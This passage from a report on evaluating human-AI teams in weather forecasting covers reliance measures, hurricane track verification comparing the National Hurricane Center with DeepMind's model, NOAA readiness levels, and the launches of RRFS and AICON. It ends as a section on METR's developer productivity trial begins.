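The human alone scores 70 and the machine alone scores 80. The team also scores 80, so the advice helps the human, but the team shows no complementarity because it does not beat the machine alone. Perfect reliance, which means accepting every correct machine answer and rejecting every wrong one that the human could have avoided, would give 90.

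| Measure | Result | What the trial must record |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: final decisions that match the advice | 88 of 100 | Advice and final decision |
| Switching: changes of mind when the two disagree | 18 of 30 | The same, plus the judgement before the advice |
| Under-reliance: correct advice rejected when the human was wrong | 6 of 20 | The same, plus the correct answer |
| Over-reliance: wrong advice adopted when the human was right | 4 of 10 | The same, plus the correct answer |

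In 70 of the 100 cases, the human had chosen the same answer as the machine before seeing its advice, so someone who never looked at the advice would have agreed with it 70 percent of the time. The 88 percent agreement rate therefore overstates how much the human relied on the advice.

Over-reliance is just as easy to misread without the earlier judgement. The machine is wrong in 20 cases, and the final decision repeats its error in 14 of them. A trial that recorded only final decisions might report an over-reliance rate of 70 percent, although in 10 of those 14 cases the human would have made the same error unaided.

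For probabilities, researchers can calculate the weight given to the advice:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A forecaster who drafts a 10 percent chance of hail, sees automated guidance of 40 percent and issues 35 percent has moved 25 of the 30 points towards the guidance, giving it a weight of 0.83. A weight of 0 means ignoring the guidance and 1 means adopting it. The measure is unreliable when the draft is close to the guidance. If a forecaster drafts 38 percent, sees 40 and issues 45 after a new radar scan, the weight is 3.5, which is meaningless as a measure of reliance. When the draft equals the guidance, the formula divides by zero.

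### Asking for a judgement first

The hazard-information trials could not produce most of these measures, because the software's first guess was on the screen from the start. Asking forecasters for their own judgement before showing them the guess would have fixed this, but it would also have changed the task. Forecasters who have committed to an answer may defend it, and so appear to rely on the software less than they do in daily work. The extra thought may also help them notice when the software is wrong, which would make the team look better than it does in daily work.

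Requiring forecasters to judge every storm before seeing any guidance would also remove one of the software's main uses, because Ling and colleagues found that forecasters used the first guesses to decide which areas to examine first. Making two versions of each plume would leave less time for watching the storms, since creating or updating one took between 30 seconds and two minutes in 2014.

A trial can limit this effect by asking forecasters for a first judgement, before they see the advice, in only a random sample of cases. Comparing final decisions in those cases with the rest shows how much the question changes behaviour. A separate control group without the advice avoids the problem and is better for measuring uplift, but it gives only the average effect and cannot show which correct answers a particular forecaster abandoned.

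### Reliance as a decision under uncertainty

The definition of over-reliance used so far depends on hindsight. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives a 70 percent chance of hail, and a forecaster who had doubted there would be hail changes their answer to "yes". There will be no hail in three out of ten such cases, and the forecaster will then count as over-reliant despite having made a sensible decision.

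*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. It separates two sources of loss: following the advice too often or too rarely overall, and following it in the wrong cases.

In the worked example, the ideal decision-maker scores 90 if the available information always reveals who is right. If the same decision-maker had to switch exactly 18 times, as the human did, all 18 switches would be to correct advice, and the score would be 60 + 18 + 10 = 88. Switching too rarely therefore accounts for only two of the human's ten lost points, and switching in the wrong cases accounts for the other eight. Encouraging this forecaster to trust the machine more would achieve little unless it also helped them recognise when the machine is wrong.

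The calculation depends heavily on what information the analyst thinks was available. If nothing on the screen distinguishes good advice from bad, the best policy is to follow the machine every time, since it is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. That policy scores 80, the same as the human, so the human appears to have lost nothing. But switching to the machine's answer in 18 of the 30 cases at random would score only 76 on average, so the human must have had some useful information or been lucky. In a real trial, that information might be a radar feature that the analyst left out of the calculation.

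The method also requires a value for each kind of error. The example treats all errors as equal, but most forecasters would rather issue a false alarm than miss a tornado, and apparent over-reliance can be good judgement when errors are weighted differently. The method also assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows how often the machine is right in each situation. Researchers would need far more cases to estimate this than the five tornadoes in the largest radar replay, and forecasters who have used a tool for four days cannot know it either. The ideal score is better used to show how much a team could still gain than to grade its members.

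### Trust in interviews and surveys

Forecasters' stated trust in the guidance is a poor substitute for these measures. In 2016, forecasters told Ling and colleagues that they were neutral to somewhat confident in the guidance. That same year, they kept most of the automated outlines but replaced nearly all the probabilities, a pattern that no single rating of trust could have predicted.

They also said they treated the guidance as confirmation when it agreed with their own analysis, and trusted their own analysis when it didn't. Such confirmation can make forecasters more confident without changing their forecasts, so measures of switching would miss it. It can also mislead them, because ProbSevere uses much of the same radar data as they do and may make the same mistakes. They relied on the software more for lightning, where they had little experience or training. Several worried that less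 experienced colleagues would do the same with other hazards.

*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024) examines how such trust forms. In 16 online interviews, National Weather Service forecasters considered a new AI product that predicted either severe hail or storm type. The interviewers asked how the product's training, inputs, performance and developers affected the forecasters' view of it, and let them try its output. Forecasters formed their judgement gradually rather than when they first saw the product. An interview at the start of a trial may therefore record an opinion that will soon change, and reliance can also change with repeated use.

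The label "AI" seems to matter less. In related interviews with 29 forecasters between 2021 and 2023, calling a product AI or machine learning did not lower their opinion of it and made some more enthusiastic, although some worried that AI could replace them. Similarly, *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (2025) reports a survey in which participants in the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment judged machine-learning products in much the same way as other guidance.

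Forecasters, researchers and academics in the survey differed notably over what makes a new product succeed in operations. Testbeds often pool the ratings of all three groups. A service that wants to know whether its forecasters will use a tool should look at the forecasters' answers separately and check them against what those forecasters did with the tool.

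## The National Hurricane Center's forecasts compared with an AI model alone

The National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, checks its official forecasts and its models against the same storms every year. This allows a comparison between an AI model alone and the people who use it, which the 2021 and 2022 storm trials did not make. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately than the official forecast up to four days ahead, and those of eastern Pacific storms more accurately from 36 hours to five days ahead. It was no better overall at predicting how strong storms would become. Forecasters could often see the model's output while they worked, so the official forecast was a team forecast, and it predicted storm paths less accurately than the AI alone at those lead times.

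### From many models to one forecast

Every six hours during a storm, forecasters at the centre predict the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. They issue the forecast three hours after its nominal starting time, before some of the guidance is available. For example, the noon run of the main US global model finishes about an hour after they issue the forecast based on noon conditions. They therefore use the 6 am run, shifted so that the storm's position and strength at noon match observations. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) call this the "early" version of a model. They compare official forecasts only with early versions, so that no model has the advantage of newer data.

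Forecasters also use consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. The simplest aids average them. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, the average is 10 miles too far west. A more elaborate aid called HCCA gives more weight to models that have done well in the past and corrects their usual biases.

The forecaster then decides how far to depart from these aids. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that a single model can change its forecast wildly from one run to the next. Specialists judge which models best capture a particular storm and blend them. They also study live data from aircraft and satellites to work out the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not do.

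### Checking forecasts against the best track

After the season, the centre compares each forecast with the "best track", a record of the storm's position and strength that it compiles after the storm. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and strength error is the absolute difference between the forecast and actual wind speeds. A forecast counts only if the system was a tropical cyclone both at the start of the forecast period and at the time the forecast was for.

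The best track, the National Hurricane Center's record of a storm's path, leaves out short wobbles, so it may lie 5 to 10 miles from where a hurricane's eye was. The centre also checks its forecasts against this record, which it produces itself. Any resulting bias is probably small compared with errors of 40 nautical miles or more in two-day track forecasts.

The centre converts errors into skill to allow for easy and difficult seasons. It uses the same formula as the Brier skill score, with average errors in place of Brier scores, and gives the result as a percentage. The baseline for track is a simple statistical model that uses the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's motion, but no data on the surrounding atmosphere. For Atlantic forecasts three days ahead in 2025, the baseline's average error was 293.5 nautical miles, against 81.4 for the official forecast and 66.5 for DeepMind.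 That gives skill of 72 percent for the official forecast and 77 percent for DeepMind. DeepMind's average error was 18 percent smaller than the centre's, although the difference in skill is only five points and Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the centre at these ranges.

### How AI models entered the centre's work

The centre began using AI weather models in operations in late June 2025. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes an initial period of verification and testing, after which forecasters gained experience with the models during the season. They had DeepMind's model, developed in partnership with the centre, and global AI models from NOAA and ECMWF. Some AI forecasts did not arrive reliably on time that year. In 2026 the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids.

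Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but had no skill at predicting storm strength. The model was trained on a coarse reanalysis and tended to weaken hurricanes too quickly. This was a serious case of the smoothing that testbed participants disliked in Aurora. DeepMind avoided it by also training its model on the recorded strengths of past storms.

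NOAA set up the Hurricane and Ocean Testbed in 2021 to try out new models and products, but did not design it for AI. *NSF AI-Ready Testbed for Tropical Cyclones*, from CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, describes a project to adapt the testbed for AI, which runs from August 2025 to July 2027. CIRA is inviting outside AI researchers to evaluate their models in the testbed by operational standards. The project team will act as their liaison, write a multi-tier test protocol, and work out what computing the testbed needs. A workshop will then help design a permanent expansion.

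This should make it easier to test a promising model fairly. However, to measure uplift, the centre would need to compare forecasters working with and without a model, and the planned activities do not include this comparison.

### The 2025 results

The tables give average errors for forecasts that both the centre and DeepMind made. They leave out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The DeepMind forecast is the average of the model's ensemble.

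Average track error, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
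| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Average strength error, in knots:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 36 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
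| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, but this advantage was gone by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the advantage grew with time and was 27 percent at four days. The official forecast predicted storm strength better at every range in the eastern Pacific, and the two were close in the Atlantic.

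Hogsett says that the official forecast is the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The centre's comparison for 2023 to 2025 agrees with this, but it excludes DeepMind's model, which was too new. The centre's own figures for track forecasts in 2025 contradict the statement.

The forecast counts overstate the amount of independent evidence. The five-day Atlantic comparison has 59 forecasts, but they come from at most 11 named storms, and consecutive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same error. DeepMind's model was also the best of a dozen models and aids in the Atlantic track comparison, and the top model in any one season has usually had some luck. A second good season would therefore be stronger evidence of skill than a larger lead in the first.

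### The 2026 season so far

DeepMind's model led again on track forecasts. Michael Lowry, a Miami hurricane specialist, reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that it did especially well at four and five days, with track errors through 6 September up to 30 percent smaller than the official forecast's at five days. It did about as well as the official forecast on storm strength, while HCCA did best. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center.

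The September figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named Atlantic storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, in October, so the September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific ended the season with 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes, according to Commander (2026) in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*.

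DeepMind's long-range advantage in 2025 was in the eastern Pacific. Its lead that year was 6 percent for five-day forecasts in the two oceans combined. If there had been nine Pacific forecasts for every Atlantic one, with the same errors in each ocean, the lead would have been 18 percent. The growth in its lead in 2026 may therefore come partly from where the storms were and partly from improvements to the model.

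Franklin's figures also predate the final best tracks. This is a minor problem, because using best tracks instead of real-time positions usually changes a season's averages very little, according to the Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*. The National Hurricane Center published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so its full figures for 2026, by ocean and lead time, will probably appear in spring 2027.

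### What the official forecast includes

The tables cannot show how people compare with a machine, because the centre has no forecast by people alone. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, is an example. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, reports that official strength forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than all the guidance up to four days ahead. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*, the company's model helped forecasters predict that Melissa would reach the top category. If so, the AI model contributed to the official forecast's advantage over it.

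The season's averages weakly suggest the same influence on track forecasts. From 2023 to 2025, official Atlantic forecasts were about as skilful as the best consensus aids. In 2025, when those aids did not yet include DeepMind, the average official error at three days was 81.4 nautical miles, between HCCA's 87.4 and DeepMind's 66.5. The errors fell in the same order in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters may have started from the consensus and moved part of the way towards DeepMind, or they may have beaten the consensus through their own judgement. Average errors cannot distinguish between these explanations.

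Comparing 2025 with earlier years does not answer the question either. The skill of official three-day track forecasts in the eastern Pacific rose from an average of 69 percent in 2020–2024 to 76 percent in 2025, but in the Atlantic it rose only from 70 to 71 percent. Skill also varies from year to year, and other models changed too.

Forecasters also try to avoid abrupt changes between forecasts, because officials planning an evacuation cannot reverse it every six hours. The error tables do not measure this consistency, and Lowry writes that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for it. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its track jumped around while the official one shifted steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

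An analyst could easily measure how much keeping the official forecast steady reduces its accuracy. The analyst would average DeepMind's latest forecast for each target time with its forecast for the same time from six hours earlier, adding earlier runs until the average was as steady as the official forecast. If the average still had smaller errors than the official forecast, steadiness would not explain the gap.

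Track and strength errors do not measure the accuracy of the centre's other products, such as storm surge warnings and forecasts of how far damaging winds extend. A better track forecast from DeepMind would inform that work but not replace it.

### Complementarity in other fields

In experiments, human-AI teams commonly do worse than their AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. These losses were concentrated in decision tasks rather than tasks such as writing. Teams tended to outperform the better of the two when it was the human, and to fall short when it was the AI.

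The track results fit this pattern, but the strength results mostly do not. In the eastern Pacific, the official strength forecast beat DeepMind at every range, although some consensus aids matched or beat it at particular ranges. Aircraft data may be part of the reason, because people can correct the AI when they have information it lacks. Without such information, they have to interpret the same evidence better than the AI does.

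The average from those experiments is also a poor guide to what forecasters should do now. It covers AI systems from before mid-2023 and combines results from tasks that have little in common with hurricane forecasting. A hurricane specialist also has many models to choose from and checks the forecast against what happened within days.

### Whether forecasters should defer more

The centre's archive can answer much of this question without a new trial. For each past forecast, an analyst can blend the two positions:

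Blended position = w × DeepMind position + (1 − w) × official position

The official forecast already includes any influence DeepMind's model had on the forecasters, so w measures how much further they should have moved toward the model. A best value of 0 would mean they had moved far enough, and a best value of 1 would mean they should have copied the model.

Whether blending the two forecasts helps depends on the direction of their errors as well as the size. If the official forecast is 60 miles too far west and DeepMind's is 40 miles too far east, a blend that gives DeepMind a weight of 0.6 puts the storm in the right place. If both are too far west by those same distances, no blend does better than DeepMind alone.

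The blend with the smallest average squared error always gives more than half the weight to the source whose own average squared error is smaller. The published averages use plain distances rather than squared ones, but they suggest the same weighting. Official tracks in 2025 would probably have been more accurate from one to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific, if forecasters had moved them more than half of the remaining distance to DeepMind's tracks.

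The forecasters could not have known this beforehand. DeepMind's model was in its first season at the centre, and the National Hurricane Center's *What the Models Are Telling Us* warns that the best model often varies from season to season. The fair test is to choose the weights using the 2025 forecasts and apply them to the 2026 forecasts, separately for each ocean and lead time. If those weights still reduce the errors, the centre has good reason to give the model more weight in track forecasts. The 2025 figures give no similar reason to defer to it for storm strength.

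Identifying which storms call for less deference is harder, because patterns are easy to find after the season. Hurricane Imelda in 2025 suggests one category to define in advance, storms on which the other models disagree. Reinhart explains that the long-range models split into two groups over Imelda's path, partly because Hurricane Humberto was nearby. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* notes that official track errors for Imelda were large, while DeepMind did very well. But a single storm cannot show that DeepMind is generally better when the other models disagree.

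A trial in the Hurricane and Ocean Testbed could study the forecasters' decisions directly. One group would start from DeepMind's track and record a reason for each departure from it. The other would start from the usual consensus. Both would have the same observations and models, and the organisers would assign whole storms to each group at random. Several forecasters could work on each storm in replays, as long as the storms used were not in the training data for DeepMind's model. The organisers could then check whether the error fell, and by how much, when forecasters departed from the track because of aircraft data, a neighbouring storm or a sudden jump in the model's forecast.

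## From trial to daily operations in weather services

NOAA moves new tools from research into daily use through nine readiness levels, none of which requires a trial comparing forecasters with and without the tool. Forecasters still influence the outcome. Their criticism in 2024 and 2025 led to changes in a major US storm model, and German forecasters worked with an AI model for six months before their weather service made it fully operational. But costs and schedules also affect these decisions, and developers often change a model after its approval.

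### The nine readiness levels

NOAA adapted its scale from one that NASA uses for new technology. The table summarises the levels in the handbook that NOAA (2017) issued for its staff.

| Level | What the developers must show | Main document or approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic research, without a particular product in mind | – |
| 2 | Applied research on a recognised need | – |
| 3 | Proof of concept | First outline of how people would use the tool |
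| 4 | The tool works in a laboratory | Business case with lifetime costs; transition plan before going further |
| 5 | A prototype meets performance targets, set in advance, in a realistic test setting | – |
| 6 | A near-complete prototype works in a test setting with the critical parts of the users' environment | Letter of support from the testbed manager, if the plan includes a testbed |
| 7 | The prototype works in operational or near-operational conditions | – |
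| 8 | The finished tool works in the users' own environment | Completed training and documentation; approval by operators or users |
| 9 | Routine use | – |

The transition plan is an agreement between the researchers and the office that will run the tool. It covers the intended users, acceptance criteria, schedule, costs and each side's responsibilities. Managers on both sides approve the plan before the heads of the offices involved sign it. The two sides also agree on decision points at which they will review the project and may end it.

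A system has the same level as its least mature part. If developers combine two commercial products at level 9 with new software at level 4, the system is at level 4. Projects can skip levels, and the handbook describes testbeds as valuable but "not required" at level 7.

Under the handbook, developers should involve future users from level 3, but users do not have to approve anything until level 8. They can approve a tool because it is reliable and easy to read, even if nobody knows whether it improves their forecasts. An office that wants stronger evidence could add a minimum improvement in forecasters' scores to the plan's acceptance criteria.

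Some parts of NOAA are stricter. At the Space Weather Prediction Center, which forecasts solar storms, developers must use a testbed at level 6. At level 8, they must run the new system alongside the live one and check how it responds to failures (NOAA SWPC (2023)).

### Testbeds and proving grounds

*What Does a Successful NOAA Testbed Look Like from an Operational Perspective?* (Lapenta, 2018) distinguishes development testing in testbeds from pre-deployment testing in operational proving grounds. In a testbed, developers can still change the tool in response to forecasters' feedback. Proving-ground tests mainly assess whether a nearly finished product is ready and suitable for operations. NOAA's offices do not use these names consistently. The Space Weather Prediction Center puts proving-ground tests at level 5, before the testbed.

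NOAA's testbeds and proving grounds completed about 100 tests a year on average (Davidson, 2018, *NOAA Testbeds and Proving Grounds*). About a third showed that a tool was ready for operations. The criteria for readiness included the tool's effect on forecasters' workflow as well as its performance and engineering. Nearly all the other tools went on to further development and testing.

Retesting makes sense when developers have repaired a fault, but it also gives a useless tool more chances to pass by luck. If such a tool had a 10 percent chance of passing each test, it would have a 41 percent chance of passing at least one of five. A service should therefore look at all of a tool's trials, not only the one it passed.

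### The Rapid Refresh Forecast System in 2024

The Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) is a conventional, physics-based model, but its path into operations shows how testbed findings affect a launch. It covers North America on a 3 km grid and starts a new forecast every hour. The National Weather Service planned to replace several older models with the RRFS and its ensemble version, REFS. Pyle (2026) explains in *RRFS/REFS Webinar* that the older models overlapped, cost too much to maintain and took up computing capacity. The original plan also included retiring the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), the hourly storm-scale model that forecasters already used, but the developers dropped that part in 2023.

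The 2024 Spring Forecasting Experiment supported that caution. Vancil and Jirak report in *Evaluation of the RRFS Ensemble Forecast System* that participants rated the HRRR significantly higher than the RRFS over 24 days. The HRRR detected more of the strong radar echoes, with a similar false alarm ratio. On several of the most dangerous days, the RRFS predicted only weak echoes where severe storms occurred, and it missed the tornado outbreak of 8 May entirely.

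Participants and organisers suspected that the RRFS's forecasts were weaker because of the formula it used to represent the effects of thunderstorms too small for the model's grid. Two members of the ensemble used a different formula and did better, but they also differed from the RRFS in other ways, so the formula may not have been the reason. Stronger evidence came after the experiment, when changing the formula in the RRFS improved its forecasts of past cases. The 2026 version uses the better formula in its main run.

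Participants rated REFS only slightly below HREF, the ensemble it was to replace. However, both ensembles included forecasts from the HRRR, and these shared forecasts may have made weaknesses in the other members of REFS harder to see.

A rainfall testbed came closer to a team trial that summer. In *2024 Flash Flood and Intense Rainfall (FFaIR) Final Report*, Trojniak and Correia describe how the organisers randomly assigned participants to forecast with either HREF or REFS. This comparison suited the Weather Service, which was going to remove HREF and needed to know how forecasts would change when forecasters had only REFS. But each group also had an experimental system that the other lacked, which could account for part of any difference between the groups.

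REFS output was incomplete so often that the organisers had to replay past events on 9 of the 25 days. They ran out of suitable cases, so participants had to forecast a day that was already under way without looking at its radar or satellite data. These failures were also evidence about whether REFS was ready for daily operations, because forecasters need to receive its output reliably.

### Official evaluation and launch

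The official evaluation ran from 14 April to 30 June 2025, according to the Environmental Modeling Center's *RRFS/REFS v1.0 Official Evaluation* (2025). Field offices submitted recommendations by the end of June, and a briefing for the director followed in August.

Pyle reports that the new system generally scored about as well as the existing storm-scale models. It predicted the timing and placement of dangerous storms well and identified heavy rain up to three days ahead. But it sometimes predicted storms that were too strong or began too early, the opposite of the main complaint in 2024. The new formula may have contributed to this, and if so, fixing one fault caused another, which only a further test could have revealed.

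Evaluators also identified two faults to correct before launch. The Great Salt Lake and other western lakes were too large in the model, and the air near the ground was too moist in very dry areas, which could make the fire danger look lower than it was. Delays to the launch gave the developers time to fix both. They left the problem of overly strong storms for a later version with a new core, the part of a model that calculates how the air moves, and hope to introduce at least some of that version in 2028.

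In blind ratings at the 2026 Spring Forecasting Experiment, the average scores of REFS and HREF for the first day ahead were within about a third of a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

The launch date moved several times. In mid-2025 the National Weather Service (2025) was aiming for early 2026. Its *Service Change Notice 26-48* (2026) set the date for 31 August, and in July the agency moved it to 6 October. The launch took place on 3 November 2026, as NOAA announced two days later.

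On the same day, the Weather Service switched off HREF and three other older systems. The meteorologist Alan Gerard describes opposition from colleagues who had spent years learning how the old models behaved (Gerard (2026), in *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida*). One scientific concern is that HREF combined models of different designs, while REFS relies mostly on variations of one. In the 2025 evaluation, REFS forecasts tended to differ too little from one another, which gives this concern some support.

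The switch also stopped Nadocast, an AI product that gave probabilities of severe weather and that the Storm Prediction Center found useful. Its developer had trained it on HREF forecasts, and it needed new ones as input. Gerard had heard that a version based on REFS was being tested, but knew of no firm plan to introduce it. Forecasters can therefore lose an AI tool, even one that has passed every test, when their service retires the model that supplies its data.

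### AICON in German forecasting offices

Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, introduced its global AI model AICON in two steps. Its developers had trained AICON on a reanalysis made with ICON, the service's conventional model. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that the AI model began running around the clock on 2 September 2025. For the next six months, forecasters compared it almost daily with ICON and other models. On 2 March 2026 it became fully operational, and its forecasts became part of the basis for official weather warnings.

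The forecasters concentrated on rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and central Europe, up to three days ahead. They judged AICON about as good as ICON and useful in their daily work. They also noticed that its maps were smoother and that it tended to underestimate strong winds and other extremes. Measurements confirmed that AICON had less small-scale detail than ICON.

The developers also checked a year of AICON's forecasts against observations. AICON predicted most surface conditions better than ICON in the first few days, but predicted surface pressure worse after about the second day. In forecasts more than three days ahead, it also repeatedly produced unrealistically heavy rain at the same points along coasts, a fault the forecasters had little chance to see. Working forecasters can identify the faults that matter in their daily work, but a service also needs systematic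 checks of places and lead times they rarely examine.

This assessment had high ecological validity because working forecasters used AICON with their usual tools on live weather. They could see its forecasts, so this was not a silent trial. Göcke and colleagues report no quantitative results from the forecasters' assessment and no comparison of warnings made with and without AICON. The six-month assessment is good evidence that forecasters found the model useful and learned its weaknesses, but not that their warnings improved.

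### NOAA's AI global models

NOAA launched three global forecasting systems in December 2025. AIGFS makes a single AI forecast, AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts, and HGEFS combines these 31 with 31 forecasts from the conventional ensemble, GEFS. NOAA built AIGFS by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast on NOAA's own data.

Demonstrations of the AI systems began in May 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. That spring, participants in the Spring Forecasting Experiment rated a NOAA-tuned version of GraphCast higher than the conventional GFS in blind evaluations.

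NOAA (2025) supported the launch with model scores and computing requirements. AIGFS predicted many large-scale weather patterns better than the GFS and had much smaller hurricane track errors at longer lead times, while using 0.3 percent of the computing resources. It predicted hurricane strength less well, although the developers had changed its training to reduce this problem. NOAA launched it with this known weakness and left further improvement to later versions. NOAA did not cite any comparison of forecasters working with and without the new models.

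The case for launching without such a trial is stronger here than for the RRFS, because NOAA kept its conventional global models and forecasters can still use them if they choose to ignore the new one. Even so, examining another model takes time, and a forecaster impressed by its hurricane track forecasts might also trust its poor forecasts of hurricane strength.

### Slow adoption at the Storm Prediction Center

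Forecasters do not necessarily start using a tool once it is available. The Storm Prediction Center has introduced several machine-learning products for tornadoes, severe wind, hail and wildfires. Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026) write in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance* that problems in developing these products and moving them into operations may have slowed forecasters' adoption of them.

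Moving a product from trial to daily operations is difficult partly because researchers and forecasters know different things. *Leveraging Co-Production to Bridge Research and Operations in Operational Meteorology* explains that researchers often do not understand operational procedures and requirements, while forecasters usually lack the time for formal research. It uses a survey from the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment to propose a process in which the two groups work together throughout a product's development. Another analysis from the same experiment emphasises thorough training and products whose behaviour can be explained to forecasters.

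Early collaboration with forecasters could prevent developers from working for years on a product that forecasters have no time to use. A controlled trial is still necessary, because forecasters who helped design a product may judge it more favourably than their colleagues would.

### When cost decides

Cost can settle a decision when a new system is about as good as the old one. This can be sensible, since the savings can pay for better models. But a trial then has to show that forecasters will do no worse after the change, and a finding of "no significant difference" is not enough because a small trial can easily miss a real decline in their performance.

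Suppose a service will accept a drop of up to 0.02 in its forecasters' critical success index. A trial finds an average drop of 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of 0.05 to a gain of 0.03. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true loss could be more than twice what the service would accept. The service should keep the old system and collect more cases until it can rule out a drop of more than 0.02. It should also set that limit before the trial, so that nobody can choose a limit to fit the results.

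### Updates after approval

A trial's result applies to the model version that people used, but weather services keep updating their models. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced a new version of AIGFS on 27 July, about seven hours after the nominal start of the first run that used it. In June, *Service Change Notice 26-57* (2026) announced a bug fix to GEFS, the conventional ensemble, on the day the fix took effect. GEFS supplies half of the forecasts in the hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, so a change to GEFS also affects HGEFS.

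Improving a model can make the team's forecasts worse for a while. Suppose forecasters have learned that a model makes hurricane winds 10 knots too weak, so they add 10 knots. If an update removes the error and they do not know about it, their forecasts will be 10 knots too strong.

A service cannot repeat a full trial after every bug fix. It could instead run each new version on a fixed set of past cases, including some in which the old version misled forecasters. If the output changes substantially, the service could warn forecasters before releasing the new version and repeat the trial with a few of them.

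### Monitoring and fallback

After launch, a service has to check that the model runs on time and that its forecasts are still good. Deutscher Wetterdienst's operators supervise AICON around the clock, with backup systems, spare computing capacity and written instructions for dealing with faults. Running the same AICON forecast twice may give slightly different results, because the developers decided that making runs exactly repeatable would take too much computing time. This could make it harder to investigate a strange forecast.

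Checks on forecast quality can be slower. NOAA scored its AI global models before launching them but did not add them to its official verification system until June 2026, six months after launch (National Weather Service, *Service Change Notice 26-60*, 2026). According to the Environmental Modeling Center's *Global Models* page, which links to the results, operations staff do not monitor the page around the clock. If a model suddenly starts producing poor forecasts but still runs on time, forecasters may be the first to notice.

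Forecasters can fall back on a conventional model if the service has kept one. NOAA still runs the GFS and GEFS alongside its AI models, and the HRRR alongside the RRFS. Such backups are not always independent. AICON starts from ICON's analysis of the current atmosphere, so an error in that analysis can affect both models.

A backup also helps only if forecasters recognise when the AI model is wrong, and the model's verification scores don't measure this. A service could keep checking for over-reliance after launch by recording forecasters' first judgements on a few randomly chosen shifts.

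## Experienced programmers working with and without AI

Programmers, unlike weather forecasters, can start using a new AI tool without waiting for an official evaluation. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether such tools made experienced programmers faster. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and found signs of a speedup, but by then many programmers did not want to work without AI, which made the estimate unreliable.

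### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

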